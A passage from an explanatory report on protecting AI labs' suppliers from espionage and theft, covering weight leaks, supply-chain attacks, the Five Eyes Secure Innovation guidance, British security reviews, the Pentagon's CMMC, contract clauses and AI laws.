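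Two older leaks suggest that outsiders with a legitimate copy can be the weak point. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the weights of a Mistral model appeared online, which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed on an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have required anyone to break into the developer's systems. But neither company had guarded these weights very closely, and there is no sign that a state was involved.

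### Which attacks the public hears about

The known cases are a biased sample, because small firms notice a smaller share of intrusions. Suppose attackers succeed 10 times against labs and 30 times against suppliers in a year. If labs notice half of these intrusions, suppliers notice a tenth, and everyone reports what they notice, the public will hear of five cases at labs and three at suppliers. Labs would look like the main target even though suppliers had suffered three times as many intrusions. A company like Google can also afford to investigate a suspicion thoroughly enough to support a court case.

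Another bias makes criminals look more important than spies. Extortion gangs announce their thefts to get money, while spies hope theirs are never discovered. The public record of attacks on suppliers therefore probably overrepresents criminals relative to states, but nobody knows by how much.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection. Proofpoint sells email security, so it has a commercial reason to publicise malicious emails. It also sees more email attacks than any other kind, and its products wouldn't find a recording device in a conference room. Its reports can still be accurate. OpenAI's account supports Proofpoint's report on SugarGh0st, for example, although OpenAI also used Proofpoint's material.

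The way hackers are identified can make this argument partly circular. Stan reports that Proofpoint linked TA419 to China by its malware, its servers and its choice of targets, which matched what Chinese spies usually look for. If hackers are identified as Chinese partly because they are interested in AI policy, their attacks are weaker evidence that China is interested in it. The malware and servers provide some independent support, but outsiders can't easily tell how much Proofpoint relied on them. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

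### Opportunity or choice?

In other industries, states have deliberately hacked suppliers to reach their customers. From about 2014, hackers whom American prosecutors linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems, and used this access to steal data from the providers' clients. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software company it chose for its reach. About 18,000 customers received the update, and from these the hackers picked about 100 companies and nine federal agencies to break into.

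It would be surprising if the same intelligence services never tried this against AI labs, but the public evidence about AI so far mainly shows that they would have the opportunity. Criminals were apparently behind the Mercor breach and the TanStack worm, and the open connection at Irregular was an accident. The Roundcube hackers chose universities with poorly maintained mail servers, but they seem to have wanted what physicists and engineers knew, and there is no sign that they were looking for a way into an AI lab.

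Some people see more coordination than this. In testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, described an "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities" by China. Such a campaign may exist, but a public list of incidents can't establish that when it mixes companies copying a competitor's answers, an engineer with a business plan, and hackers whose employer is uncertain.

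The known cases are better described as adversaries going where the information is and using whatever access they can get, whether through a supplier, a lab's employee or a lab's public product. This could change as labs improve their security. In the earlier example, if better security cut the chance of successfully robbing the lab from 5% to 2%, the expected gain would fall from 2 to −1. The expected gain from attacking the contractor with useful information would still be 6.5, so even a state with the resources to attack both would have reason to attack only the contractor.

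## What does the Five Eyes Secure Innovation guidance ask of startups, and does it work?

Secure Innovation is security advice that the Five Eyes intelligence partners publish for young technology companies and their investors. The agencies ask startups to put someone in charge of security, decide what most needs protecting, limit access to it, and check the people they hire and work with. These steps are mostly cheap, and some of them would have prevented or limited attacks like those at data contractors and AI startups. The agencies have published little about how many startups follow the advice, and apparently nothing about whether it reduces breaches.

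The advice began in Britain. HSToday reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the predecessor of NPSA, MI5's protective security arm, wrote it in consultation with technology companies and launched it at CYBERUK, an NCSC conference. In October 2023 the heads of the five countries' domestic security agencies appeared together at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, which Computer Weekly reported was their first time sharing a public stage. They announced five principles: know the threats, then secure your environment, your products, your partnerships and your growth.

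A joint campaign followed on 28 October 2024. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*, each country now had its own version of the full guidance, which had previously been available only in Britain. More than 500 British companies had already used the guidance to draw up an action plan, though nobody has said how many carried out their plans.

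### The principles at a twelve-person startup

If the startup that makes the chip-design program for Heron follows the advice, it first has to consider how someone might get at its work. ODNI, the American intelligence office, lists seven routes: insiders, computer intrusion, physical theft, foreign travel, investment, foreign laws and suppliers. This startup has one small office and no foreign branch, so it should probably spend most of its time on insiders, intrusion, investors and the software it relies on.

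Most of the practical work comes under the second principle, a secure environment. New Zealand's agencies recommend a security lead at board or senior level, so a founder would take the job rather than the person who looks after the servers. The founder lists the assets the company can't afford to lose, including know-how and relationships as well as code. The company then puts a barrier around each one, gives access only to people who need it, and watches for unusual activity. The agencies also recommend basics such as a second login step for important accounts and backups kept apart from the main system.

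The asset list works less well for suppliers. The agencies tell founders to start with whatever is most critical to their own company's success, so a founder would naturally list the simulation code and the customer contracts. The lab's fault reports on Heron might be left out, because they matter far more to the lab than to the startup. A founder who supplies a lab should also ask what the customer would lose.

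Securing products means building security in from the start and keeping track of who can see the ideas behind them. New Zealand's agencies suggest a software bill of materials, a list of the outside components in a program. If a free library turns out to be malicious, the company can check the list instead of searching every machine. ODNI suggests intellectual property clauses in employment contracts, but warns that legal protection doesn't make an idea secure.

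Before a partnership, ODNI wants founders to ask why they are collaborating, who the partner is and what they will share. The "who" question takes the most work, since it covers the source of the partner's money, any links to foreign militaries or security services, and whether a government could legally force the partner to hand over data. On what to share, ODNI advises founders to decide early which data the partner needs, keep sensitive systems separate, and plan how to get the data back when the project ends. It also recommends writing security requirements into the contract. It considers confidentiality agreements a useful deterrent but unlikely to stop someone intentionally hostile.

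As a company grows, its founders will no longer know everyone personally, so the guidance covers pre-employment checks. ODNI's list of possible checks includes identity, immigration status, education, work history, criminal and financial records, references and public information. Under the guidance, staff who travel should also consider why and how someone might target them. New Zealand's agencies advise against unknown public Wi-Fi and suggest setting up devices so that the company can lock or erase them remotely. A company that expands abroad also needs to know the local law. In Russia, for instance, the security service can compel a company to share data stored there and stop it from telling the data's owner.

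The startup also needs an incident plan that sets out whom to call, who makes the critical decisions, who keeps the record, and what happens if a key person is away. The agencies want reporting to be easy, routine and free of blame, which would help an employee who gets an odd message and doesn't know whom to tell. ODNI's list of warning signs in staff is harder to use because it includes conflict at work, changed working patterns and debt, which might apply to many employees at a startup near a deadline. ODNI sensibly suggests helping such employees with their difficulties.

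### Five versions of the same advice

Each country wrote its own guidance based on the shared principles. MailGuard's *Cybersecurity principles for tech startups and innovators from the Five Eyes alliance*, a blog post by an email security company, describes Australia's version as a "placemat" focused on cyber security. New Zealand's is 33 pages long, according to iStart's *The spies guide to keeping secrets*.

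| Country | Form | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Booklets and summaries for companies and investors; a quick start guide | Action plans and subsidised security reviews |
| United States | Papers on general advice, scenarios, travel and due diligence; a separate set for investors | Real cases, each with suggested measures |
| Canada | Two short web pages | Also addresses researchers and universities; gives a 24-hour intelligence service telephone number |
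| Australia | A "placemat" | Emphasis on cyber security |
| New Zealand | A 33-page guide | Bill of materials, screening checklist, three local cases |

Canada's guidance is the vaguest. Its page for companies tells founders to do due diligence on all prospective partners, but it doesn't list screening checks or outline an incident plan. A Canadian founder would be better off reading the New Zealand guide, except for its advice on local law and reporting.

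The main American, Canadian and New Zealand texts don't mention AI models, training data or rubrics, and an April 2026 copy of the British campaign page lists no separate edition for AI companies. General advice doesn't go out of date every few months, but it leaves a founder to work out alone that things that look too dull to protect, such as a rubric, a project name or an early login to an unreleased model, belong on the asset list.

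### The advice for investors

Investors get their own guidance because they can ask questions that founders feel obliged to answer. ODNI suggests asking whether the board discusses security, whether the company has identified its most valuable assets, and whether it has tested its incident plan. Investors should also find out who else has invested, since a sanctioned fund could make it hard to raise more money or sell the company later. Canada's page for investors puts special emphasis on investors from countries that Canada may see as hostile.

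ODNI's most useful suggestion is to build security requirements into the funding agreement. A founder who ignores government guidance will probably listen to someone about to invest £3 million. However, investors compete for promising startups, and an investor who insists on extra conditions may lose the deal to one who doesn't.

### What happened to the American page

The agencies haven't withdrawn the advice, although the original American campaign website now carries a notice that it is archived and no longer updated. *Resources*, a web page from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI that issued the guidance, still lists the company and investor documents. All of them date from October 2024, so the core advice hasn't changed.

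Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that ODNI was considering cuts to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. In September 2026 the centre still existed and still listed work with the private sector among its duties, though this doesn't show how many people it has for that work.

New warnings have come out as separate bulletins. ODNI's *U.S. and Canadian Intelligence Partners Issue Guidance to Protect Western Tech Startups* (2025) announced one about international pitch competitions, where startups present their plans to judges to win money or attention. The agencies were most worried about competitions whose organisers have ties to the Chinese government or Communist Party. It is difficult for founders to be careful at these events because they have to impress people they know little about.

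In an April bulletin on insiders, ODNI (2026) warned that foreign actors facing American restrictions use people from third countries to help acquire technology. An employer who looked only for Chinese or Russian passports would miss these people, which is another reason to doubt that screening by nationality works well.

British officials have become blunter. Koopman (2026) reports in *'Expect to be spied on'* that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told technology startups in October 2026 to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors and sort your cybersecurity". McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. Koopman describes its job as assessing threats that come from AI, so it may not do much to help AI startups protect themselves.

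### Would it have stopped real attacks?

The measures would have helped to different degrees against four attacks that AI companies have suffered or could easily suffer:

| Attack | Most useful measures | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious version of a free library | Bill of materials, limited access, incident plan | The attacker gets in but has less time and finds less |
| Job applicant with a stolen identity | Screening, limited access, monitoring | Screening catches careless applicants; a good one may pass |
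| Investor who wants information | Due diligence, sharing in stages | The startup probably reveals little |
| Project documents open to anyone with the link | Limited access, regular checks of who has it | Outsiders can't read them |

The guidance would have been least effective at keeping out the malicious library, because a supplier questionnaire sent months earlier would not have revealed LiteLLM's bad versions. With a bill of materials, a company could have checked within minutes whether it used the library. That speed matters because TeamPCP quickly used the keys it stole.

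New Zealand's advice that companies set systems to update automatically wherever they can could have made things worse, because the guide doesn't distinguish between devices and software libraries. Automatic updates are right for laptops and for mail servers like the ones that hackers attacked at universities, but a project that automatically installed the newest version of every library could have downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM. A startup should update its devices quickly but wait a few days before taking a new library version, unless that version fixes a serious flaw.

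Screening is similarly limited because most checks on ODNI's list examine an identity and can't establish whether the applicant is its real owner. KnowBe4 interviewed its North Korean applicant, ran a background check and contacted his references, and still hired him. Meeting new employees in person before giving them a laptop would make the fraud much harder, but it isn't on the list. If an impostor is hired anyway, limiting what they can access matters more than any check.

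Screening can also come too early, as an American case shows. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024) describes an employee who promoted himself to the Chinese government, resigned, bought a one-way ticket to China and was carrying his employer's proprietary algorithm when officials stopped him at the airport. The centre recommends screening, training, a better security culture and an assessment of the risks in each role. The employee was Xiang Haitao, who had worked for the seed company Monsanto and its subsidiary for about nine years. Monsanto would have learned little from checks at hiring about what he would do nine years later, so the limits on his role were probably more important.

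The advice works best against investors who are after a startup's sensitive data. American agencies had already warned in July 2024 that foreign actors were using investment to get it, as ITPro's *'Foreign threat actors' are targeting US tech startups to steal IP* reports. A founder who asks where the money comes from and withholds customer names until late in the talks gives such an investor little useful information. An investor who hides behind several respectable-looking companies might still pass the checks, but would have to invest before seeing anything valuable.

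The New Zealand guide has the closest thing to a recorded success. A technology company ran basic checks on a potential customer, found undisclosed links to a foreign state and ended the talks. The agencies believe this prevented a probable state attempt to get the company's technology. They don't name the company or the state, and the company may have run the checks without having seen the advice.

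Scale AI's open documents would have been the easiest problem to fix, because limiting each file to the people on the project takes one change of setting. Scale was a large company that must have known about access controls, so it probably didn't leave the files open out of ignorance. Fixing the problem also required someone to check the settings regularly and be willing to slow down thousands of workers who found the open links convenient.

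### The British security reviews

Besides publishing advice, Britain has subsidised security reviews for small technology companies since July 2025. A review costs £3,000, of which the government pays £2,500 and the company £500. According to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, the company must be registered in the UK, have fewer than 250 staff and work in one of the listed fields, which include AI. It chooses an approved professional, who visits the site, compares the company's practices with a framework from NPSA and the NCSC, and writes a confidential report. A follow-up six months later checks what has improved.

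The money pays only for the review, not for the recommended fixes or a penetration test, in which a professional tries to break into the company's systems. Each company also gets a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. The review isn't a certificate, and Innovate UK offers no logo, because nobody audits whether a company has carried out the recommendations. A frontier lab therefore shouldn't accept a review as proof that a supplier's security is good, though it could reasonably ask to see the report and what the supplier did about it.

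The government first offered reviews to up to 500 companies, and *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2025) gave March 2026 as the end date. The scheme is now due to run until 2029 and support up to 1,000 companies in total. The current round has more than 300 grants and closes on 31 January 2027.

These are all numbers of places on offer, and Innovate UK doesn't report how many companies have completed a review. *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement*, by Business West, a business organisation that helps promote the scheme, mentions sign-ups from all over the country but gives no count. The extension to 2029 could mean that demand was strong, or that the first 500 places took longer to fill than planned.

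Even if fully subscribed, the scheme would reach only a minority of the companies that might need it. A British government study counted more than 5,800 AI companies in 2024. If all 1,000 reviews went to these companies, about five in six would still not get one, and AI is only one of some twenty eligible fields.

### Two uses of 98%

The best-known evidence for the reviews is a 98% figure, which the UK government's July 2025 press release uses in two different ways. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, says in it that 98% of businesses say they lack the knowledge to identify security threats. The release also says that after a 2023 pilot, 98% of participants said they now had enough knowledge to identify the threats to their business, and the same percentage committed to further action.

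Both statements could be true if almost every company started out ignorant and almost every participant finished well informed. But the release gives no source for the minister's figure, and the wording is so similar that somebody may have accidentally reversed the pilot's result. Until the government publishes a separate survey, the minister's figure is not good evidence of how little small firms know.

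The pilot's own result is also weak evidence. The release doesn't give the number of participants. If 98% is a rounded figure, at least 40 companies must have replied, because one dissenter in a smaller group would give a lower percentage, but the pilot may not have been much larger. The participants had volunteered and had just received expert advice. Founders can also be wrong about how well informed they are, and they can easily promise to do more about security without following through.

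There is a little evidence of changed behaviour. Business West's *Why Every Business Should Consider a Secure Innovation Security Review* describes how one company, Intanify, introduced encrypted connections for remote staff, a more detailed risk register and monthly security reviews. Its co-founder said the report also cut the time needed to take on clients by at least a few weeks. This supports the agencies' argument that good security can attract customers, but the evidence comes from one satisfied company in a promotional article.

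Innovate UK could produce better evidence by comparing reviewed companies with eligible ones that applied after the places ran out. It already collects questionnaires and feedback, partly to assess changes in behaviour. Suppose the reviews raise the share of companies that screen new staff from 45%, as NPSA's figures imply, to 65%. With about 100 companies in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, and the current round alone is large enough for this.

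Measuring breaches would be much harder. If reviews cut the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 15%, the same test would need about 900 companies in each group, nearly as many as the whole scheme will support by 2029. Reviewed companies might also report more breaches at first because they had learned to notice them. The lack of breach figures is therefore more understandable than the lack of a published figure for something as simple as screening.

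### Is it worth a founder's time?

NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* acknowledges that running a new company may be stressful enough without having to think about security. It says that spending a small amount of time now makes security cheaper and more effective later, and offers the quick start guide for that reason. Changing who can read the company's files takes an afternoon when there are twelve employees, but much longer when there are 200 and half of them have built their work around the old arrangement.

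The arithmetic supports NPSA. The startup invented earlier has a 20% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it £2 million. If a founder's time is worth £1,000 a day, three days plus the £500 fee cost £3,500. The company recovers that in a year if the resulting changes lower its chance of a breach by 0.175 percentage points, to about 19.8%. Limiting access and turning on a second login step would very likely achieve at least that much.

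But three days is enough only if the founder knows what to do first. The New Zealand guide lists more than 25 further resources at the end, and spending an hour on each would take most of a working week. Much of the other advice begins with "consider", so a founder can follow it without changing anything. A company that can't afford a security officer might get more from a one-page list of five instructions in order of importance, starting with controlling access to customers' files and naming someone to whom staff can report odd messages.

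The advice is also voluntary, so it probably attracts founders who already care about security. A founder who pays £500 and spends several days on a review is unlikely to have neglected basics such as changing the administrator password. Contracts and law could reach founders who do neglect them, but advice alone may not.

Innovate UK argues that even a small company can discourage a state, because state actors weigh risks and benefits when they choose a target. The attacker's formula gives the same result. In the first example, the attacker expected to gain 6.6 from a contractor with rubrics worth 10, and 3 from the lab. Suppose better security cuts the chance of success from 80% to 50%, doubles the cost to 2 and raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%. The expected gain from the contractor falls to 5 − 2 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is less than the 3 from the lab.

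This helps the contractor, but not necessarily the lab. If another supplier holds the same rubrics and hasn't improved its security, the attacker can target that supplier instead and still expect to gain 6.6. The lab is safer only when every supplier that holds the same information improves, and a voluntary scheme can't ensure that.

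## Can contracts, shared services and law close the gap?

Where voluntary advice fails, a lab can make security a condition of payment. Governments and industry bodies can provide shared protection that a small firm couldn't afford alone. Legislatures can make some measures compulsory, though current AI laws barely cover suppliers. Contracts look the most promising, because the lab knows what it has given a supplier and bears much of the loss if that material leaks.

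### What a lab can put in a contract

The cheapest measure is to share less information. A radiologist who grades answers about chest X-rays doesn't need to see the name Heron or the order for a chip-design program.

A lab can also keep the files on its own systems and let graders open one task at a time. If Mercor's customers had all worked this way, the hackers could still have taken passports and interviews, but they would have found few rubrics. They might have stolen workers' logins to the labs instead, so each login would need a second verification step and a limit on how many tasks it could open. A worker could still photograph the screen. The lab would pay for most of this. The contractor would find it harder to reuse what it learned from one customer on the next customer's project, which the lab might see as an advantage.

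Contract clauses can cover whatever has to stay with the supplier. A supplier could promise to report a breach within a day, store each customer's files separately and delete them when the project ends. According to VentureBeat, the usual questionnaires cover encryption and access but not who controls the free software a supplier uses. It suggests waiting before installing new versions. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, and waiting costs a small firm almost nothing. VentureBeat also wants software maintainers to log in with a physical security key, but a twelve-person startup can't demand that of volunteers whose library it uses for free.

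The labs have said little in public about what they require of suppliers. The clearest statement since spring 2026 came from Anthropic, which said after the incidents at Irregular that outside partners must meet certain conditions before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Meta went further and stopped its work with Mercor, but Mercor kept growing, so the threat of losing one customer may not deter a large contractor much.

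### The SL5 draft's rules for suppliers

The most detailed proposal is a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It would have a lab keep an inventory of its suppliers, recording what each provides, which project uses it and how critical it is. The lab would continuously assess them all against the same criteria. Its contracts would extend security requirements to subcontractors, and it would examine its suppliers' suppliers. Each outside developer would get one of five sensitivity levels, which would determine how closely the lab vets them. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't mean either company follows it.

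With such an inventory, a customer would have quickly known which projects the Mercor breach affected, but the inventory wouldn't have kept the hackers out. The draft also gives much more attention to chips than to data contractors. Its detailed data rules cover data coming into the lab, which must stay in an isolated area until the lab has screened it for hidden attacks. The draft concedes that nobody can yet reliably detect sophisticated ones. Rubrics that the lab sends to a contractor fall only under the general supplier rules.

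The draft also recommends using several suppliers, where possible, to avoid depending on one. This is sensible for chips, but each additional supplier that holds secrets is another place a thief could steal them from.

### What happened when the Pentagon tried this

The US defence department has used security clauses with far more small suppliers than any AI lab has. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, contractors holding sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow a federal security standard since 2017. For eight years the department largely relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. When its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the standard. A lab that relies on signed questionnaires could easily have suppliers that break its security terms without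 the lab knowing.

The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to get better evidence. Phase I, which lets contractors assess themselves, began in November 2025. Phase II would have required many of them to pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it in July. The department still requires self-assessments and carries out some checks of its own. A task force is reviewing the scheme and outlined short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

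Cost was the main reason for the suspension. The department had estimated that a small company that already met the standard would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including $31,000 for the assessor. SBA (2026), from the federal Small Business Administration, also counts the cost of meeting the standard, and puts the total at about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one. On these figures, dropping the outside assessment saves only about a third of the total. Much of the rest probably pays for measures that contractors should have had since 2017.

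Even so, $593,800 is far more than the invented startup's £147,000 ceiling for spending on security for its own sake. The contractor usually pays first and may recover some of the cost under certain contracts, but a newcomer has to spend the money before it has won any work. CSIS also found that large contractors were demanding the stricter level from small subcontractors that held no sensitive information, as a kind of insurance, and a lab's lawyers might well do the same.

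There were also too few assessors. SBA counted about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small businesses, or roughly 1,200 businesses each, although some businesses could have assessed themselves.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of over 1,100 responses to the review supported the suspension, though contractors facing the cost of compliance had the most reason to reply. Cummings (2026) writes in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that EDUCAUSE, which represents university technology staff, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts. But Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

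Arrington has a point, because self-assessment isn't working very well. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubt their own scores even though those scores are at a record high. But an outside assessment every three years also reveals little about what a company has installed since the last one. A lab could make shorter and more frequent checks, for example by asking a supplier each month to show who can open its files.

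### Protection that small firms could share

Suppliers could also pool information about attacks. More than 20 experts took part in the research for *AI Security Priorities*, and Gekker and colleagues report that they ranked information sharing second in importance among all the measures they considered. Some of the paper's proposals already exist in part, but often not for the firms that need them most:

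| Service | Status | Can a small AI supplier use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | In place since March 2025 | No, it is for member companies, which are large developers |
| Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse | Operating | Unclear |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Under discussion in February 2026 | Unknown |
| Free US government security services for defence contractors | Available | Only with defence work |
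| Britain's Early Warning alerts | Available, free | Yes, if it is British |
| Government-backed vetting and secure computing sites for AI work | Mostly proposed | Not yet |

The AI-ISAC comes closest to what suppliers need. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned three government bodies to set it up so that companies could share information about AI security threats. But Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes the official describing an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date. Gold Eagle has moved faster, and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that it has started to receive information about software flaws and prioritise repairs. That would help suppliers deal with a flawed software library, but probably not with a consultancy that repeatedly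 phones engineers.

Other official channels include a CISA (2025) playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security information with the government. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, also works with industry and academics through its Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly called the AI Security Center.

An exchange would have made only a modest difference at Irregular. The fault had lasted for months, and a direct warning from Anthropic could have reached OpenAI about five days sooner. The benefit could be much larger after an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where a company alerted in the first hour could have replaced its keys before TeamPCP used them.

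Government services cost the taxpayer money, and industry exchanges usually charge their members. For a small firm, the time it takes to read the alerts is a bigger burden than any fee. If 30 arrive each week and each takes ten minutes to check, that is five hours of work. A lab could filter the alerts and forward only those about software its suppliers use.

### A shared building for sensitive work

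Evaluators and academics could also share a secure facility instead of each building their own. Britain's Office for National Statistics already runs a similar system for confidential data, in which approved researchers do their analysis and staff check the results before releasing them. A university group could study an unreleased model in the same way and take home measurements but not transcripts.

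At Irregular, a test site with no physical connection to the internet would have prevented the break-ins. But the site would hold several labs' models and results, so it would need better security than any one evaluator has now. Researchers would have to queue and perhaps travel, and a lab might worry about who else was using the building.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host secure computing, since they already protect nuclear secrets. They think AI labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. They argue that public funding is justified because the whole country benefits from the strongest protection, so no company has enough reason to pay for it. Several of the paper's authors work at Irregular, which could gain business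 from some of its recommendations, but the argument for public funding is a standard one that doesn't depend on who makes it.

The paper also proposes government background checks on people with access to sensitive AI work, which would cover things ordinary checks miss, such as foreign contacts and financial trouble. These checks could work for a dozen evaluators, but hardly for the 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models.

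### Do the new AI laws reach suppliers?

The main laws and commitments put their duties on the developer:

| Law or commitment | Who has duties | Security incidents to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, if it leads to death or injury; normally within 15 days |
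| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, on similar lines | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models; the security duties apply to the most powerful | Serious incidents; under the code, within five days for a serious breach such as copied weights |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed it | The deadlines announced so far concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls |

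California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it imposes no equivalent duty on the firms that write rubrics for them. Its reporting rule is also narrow. The Mercor breach apparently involved no weights and injured nobody, so the law wouldn't have required a report. Even a theft of weights might not have to be reported, because the rule covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

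The European rules reach a little further. The voluntary code of practice for developers calls for background checks on contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, and expects outside evaluators to have suitable information security. These provisions could affect some staff at a cloud partner or a firm like Irregular, but the developer remains responsible for meeting them. They would barely affect a data contractor that holds only rubrics.

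The White House Accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Nvidia is a supplier, but the six include no small suppliers. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors would be well placed to ask how each company checks its suppliers.

Older laws apply directly to some suppliers. The EU's NIS2 directive requires most cloud companies with at least 50 employees to manage their security risks and report significant incidents, starting with a warning within 24 hours. Privacy laws can require a data contractor to tell its workers when someone steals their passports. A lab needs a contract to ensure that the contractor reports a stolen rubric, because privacy laws don't require that.

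The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would improve how the government records and handles AI security and safety incidents, but it has not become law. A modest extension of the state laws would require developers to report confidentially any supplier breach that exposed unreleased models or training secrets. Developers would do most of the work because they would file the reports. Small suppliers would only have to tell their customer promptly, which a good contract should require anyway.

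### Would strict rules leave fewer, bigger targets?

The main objection to heavy requirements is that large suppliers can afford them and small ones can't. If small suppliers stop working with the labs, more of the labs' secrets will be concentrated in fewer companies. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research suggested Phase II would drive many businesses out of defence work. The Pentagon suspended Phase II before it took effect, so nobody knows how many would have left.

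Suppose ten suppliers each hold a tenth of a lab's confidential material and have a 10% yearly chance of losing it. On average, the lab loses 10% of the material a year. Strict rules then halve each supplier's risk but drive five of them out, so the remaining five hold a fifth each. The average loss falls to 5%, although each breach exposes twice as much. A larger store attracts more determined attackers. If they push each supplier's risk back up to 10%, the average loss returns to 10%, in fewer but larger breaches.

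The objection to concentration is weaker when every supplier holds the same secret. If ten suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 65%. With five suppliers at 5% each, it is about 23%. So although concentration is a reason to worry about a company like Mercor, which serves several competing labs, it isn't a good reason to give the same rubric to ten small firms.

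Requirements can also depend on what a supplier holds. CMMC already sets 15 requirements for contractors with only basic contract information and 110 for those with more sensitive information. A startup that sells a lab a mock accounting program, and knows nothing about the model that will use it, might need only a second login step, a waiting period for new software and a named person to take reports. A contractor that holds rubrics might also have to store each customer's files separately and prove once a year that it does.

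Scaling security requirements to a firm's size doesn't work when a small firm holds something very sensitive. An evaluator with eight employees and access to a version of Heron without safeguards needs an isolated system that has been tested and someone monitoring the network, however small its budget. The lab could include these in what it pays for the test, and the earlier example of a startup and its customer suggests that this would be good value for the lab. If the lab won't pay, it can let the evaluator's staff run the tests on the lab's own machines.
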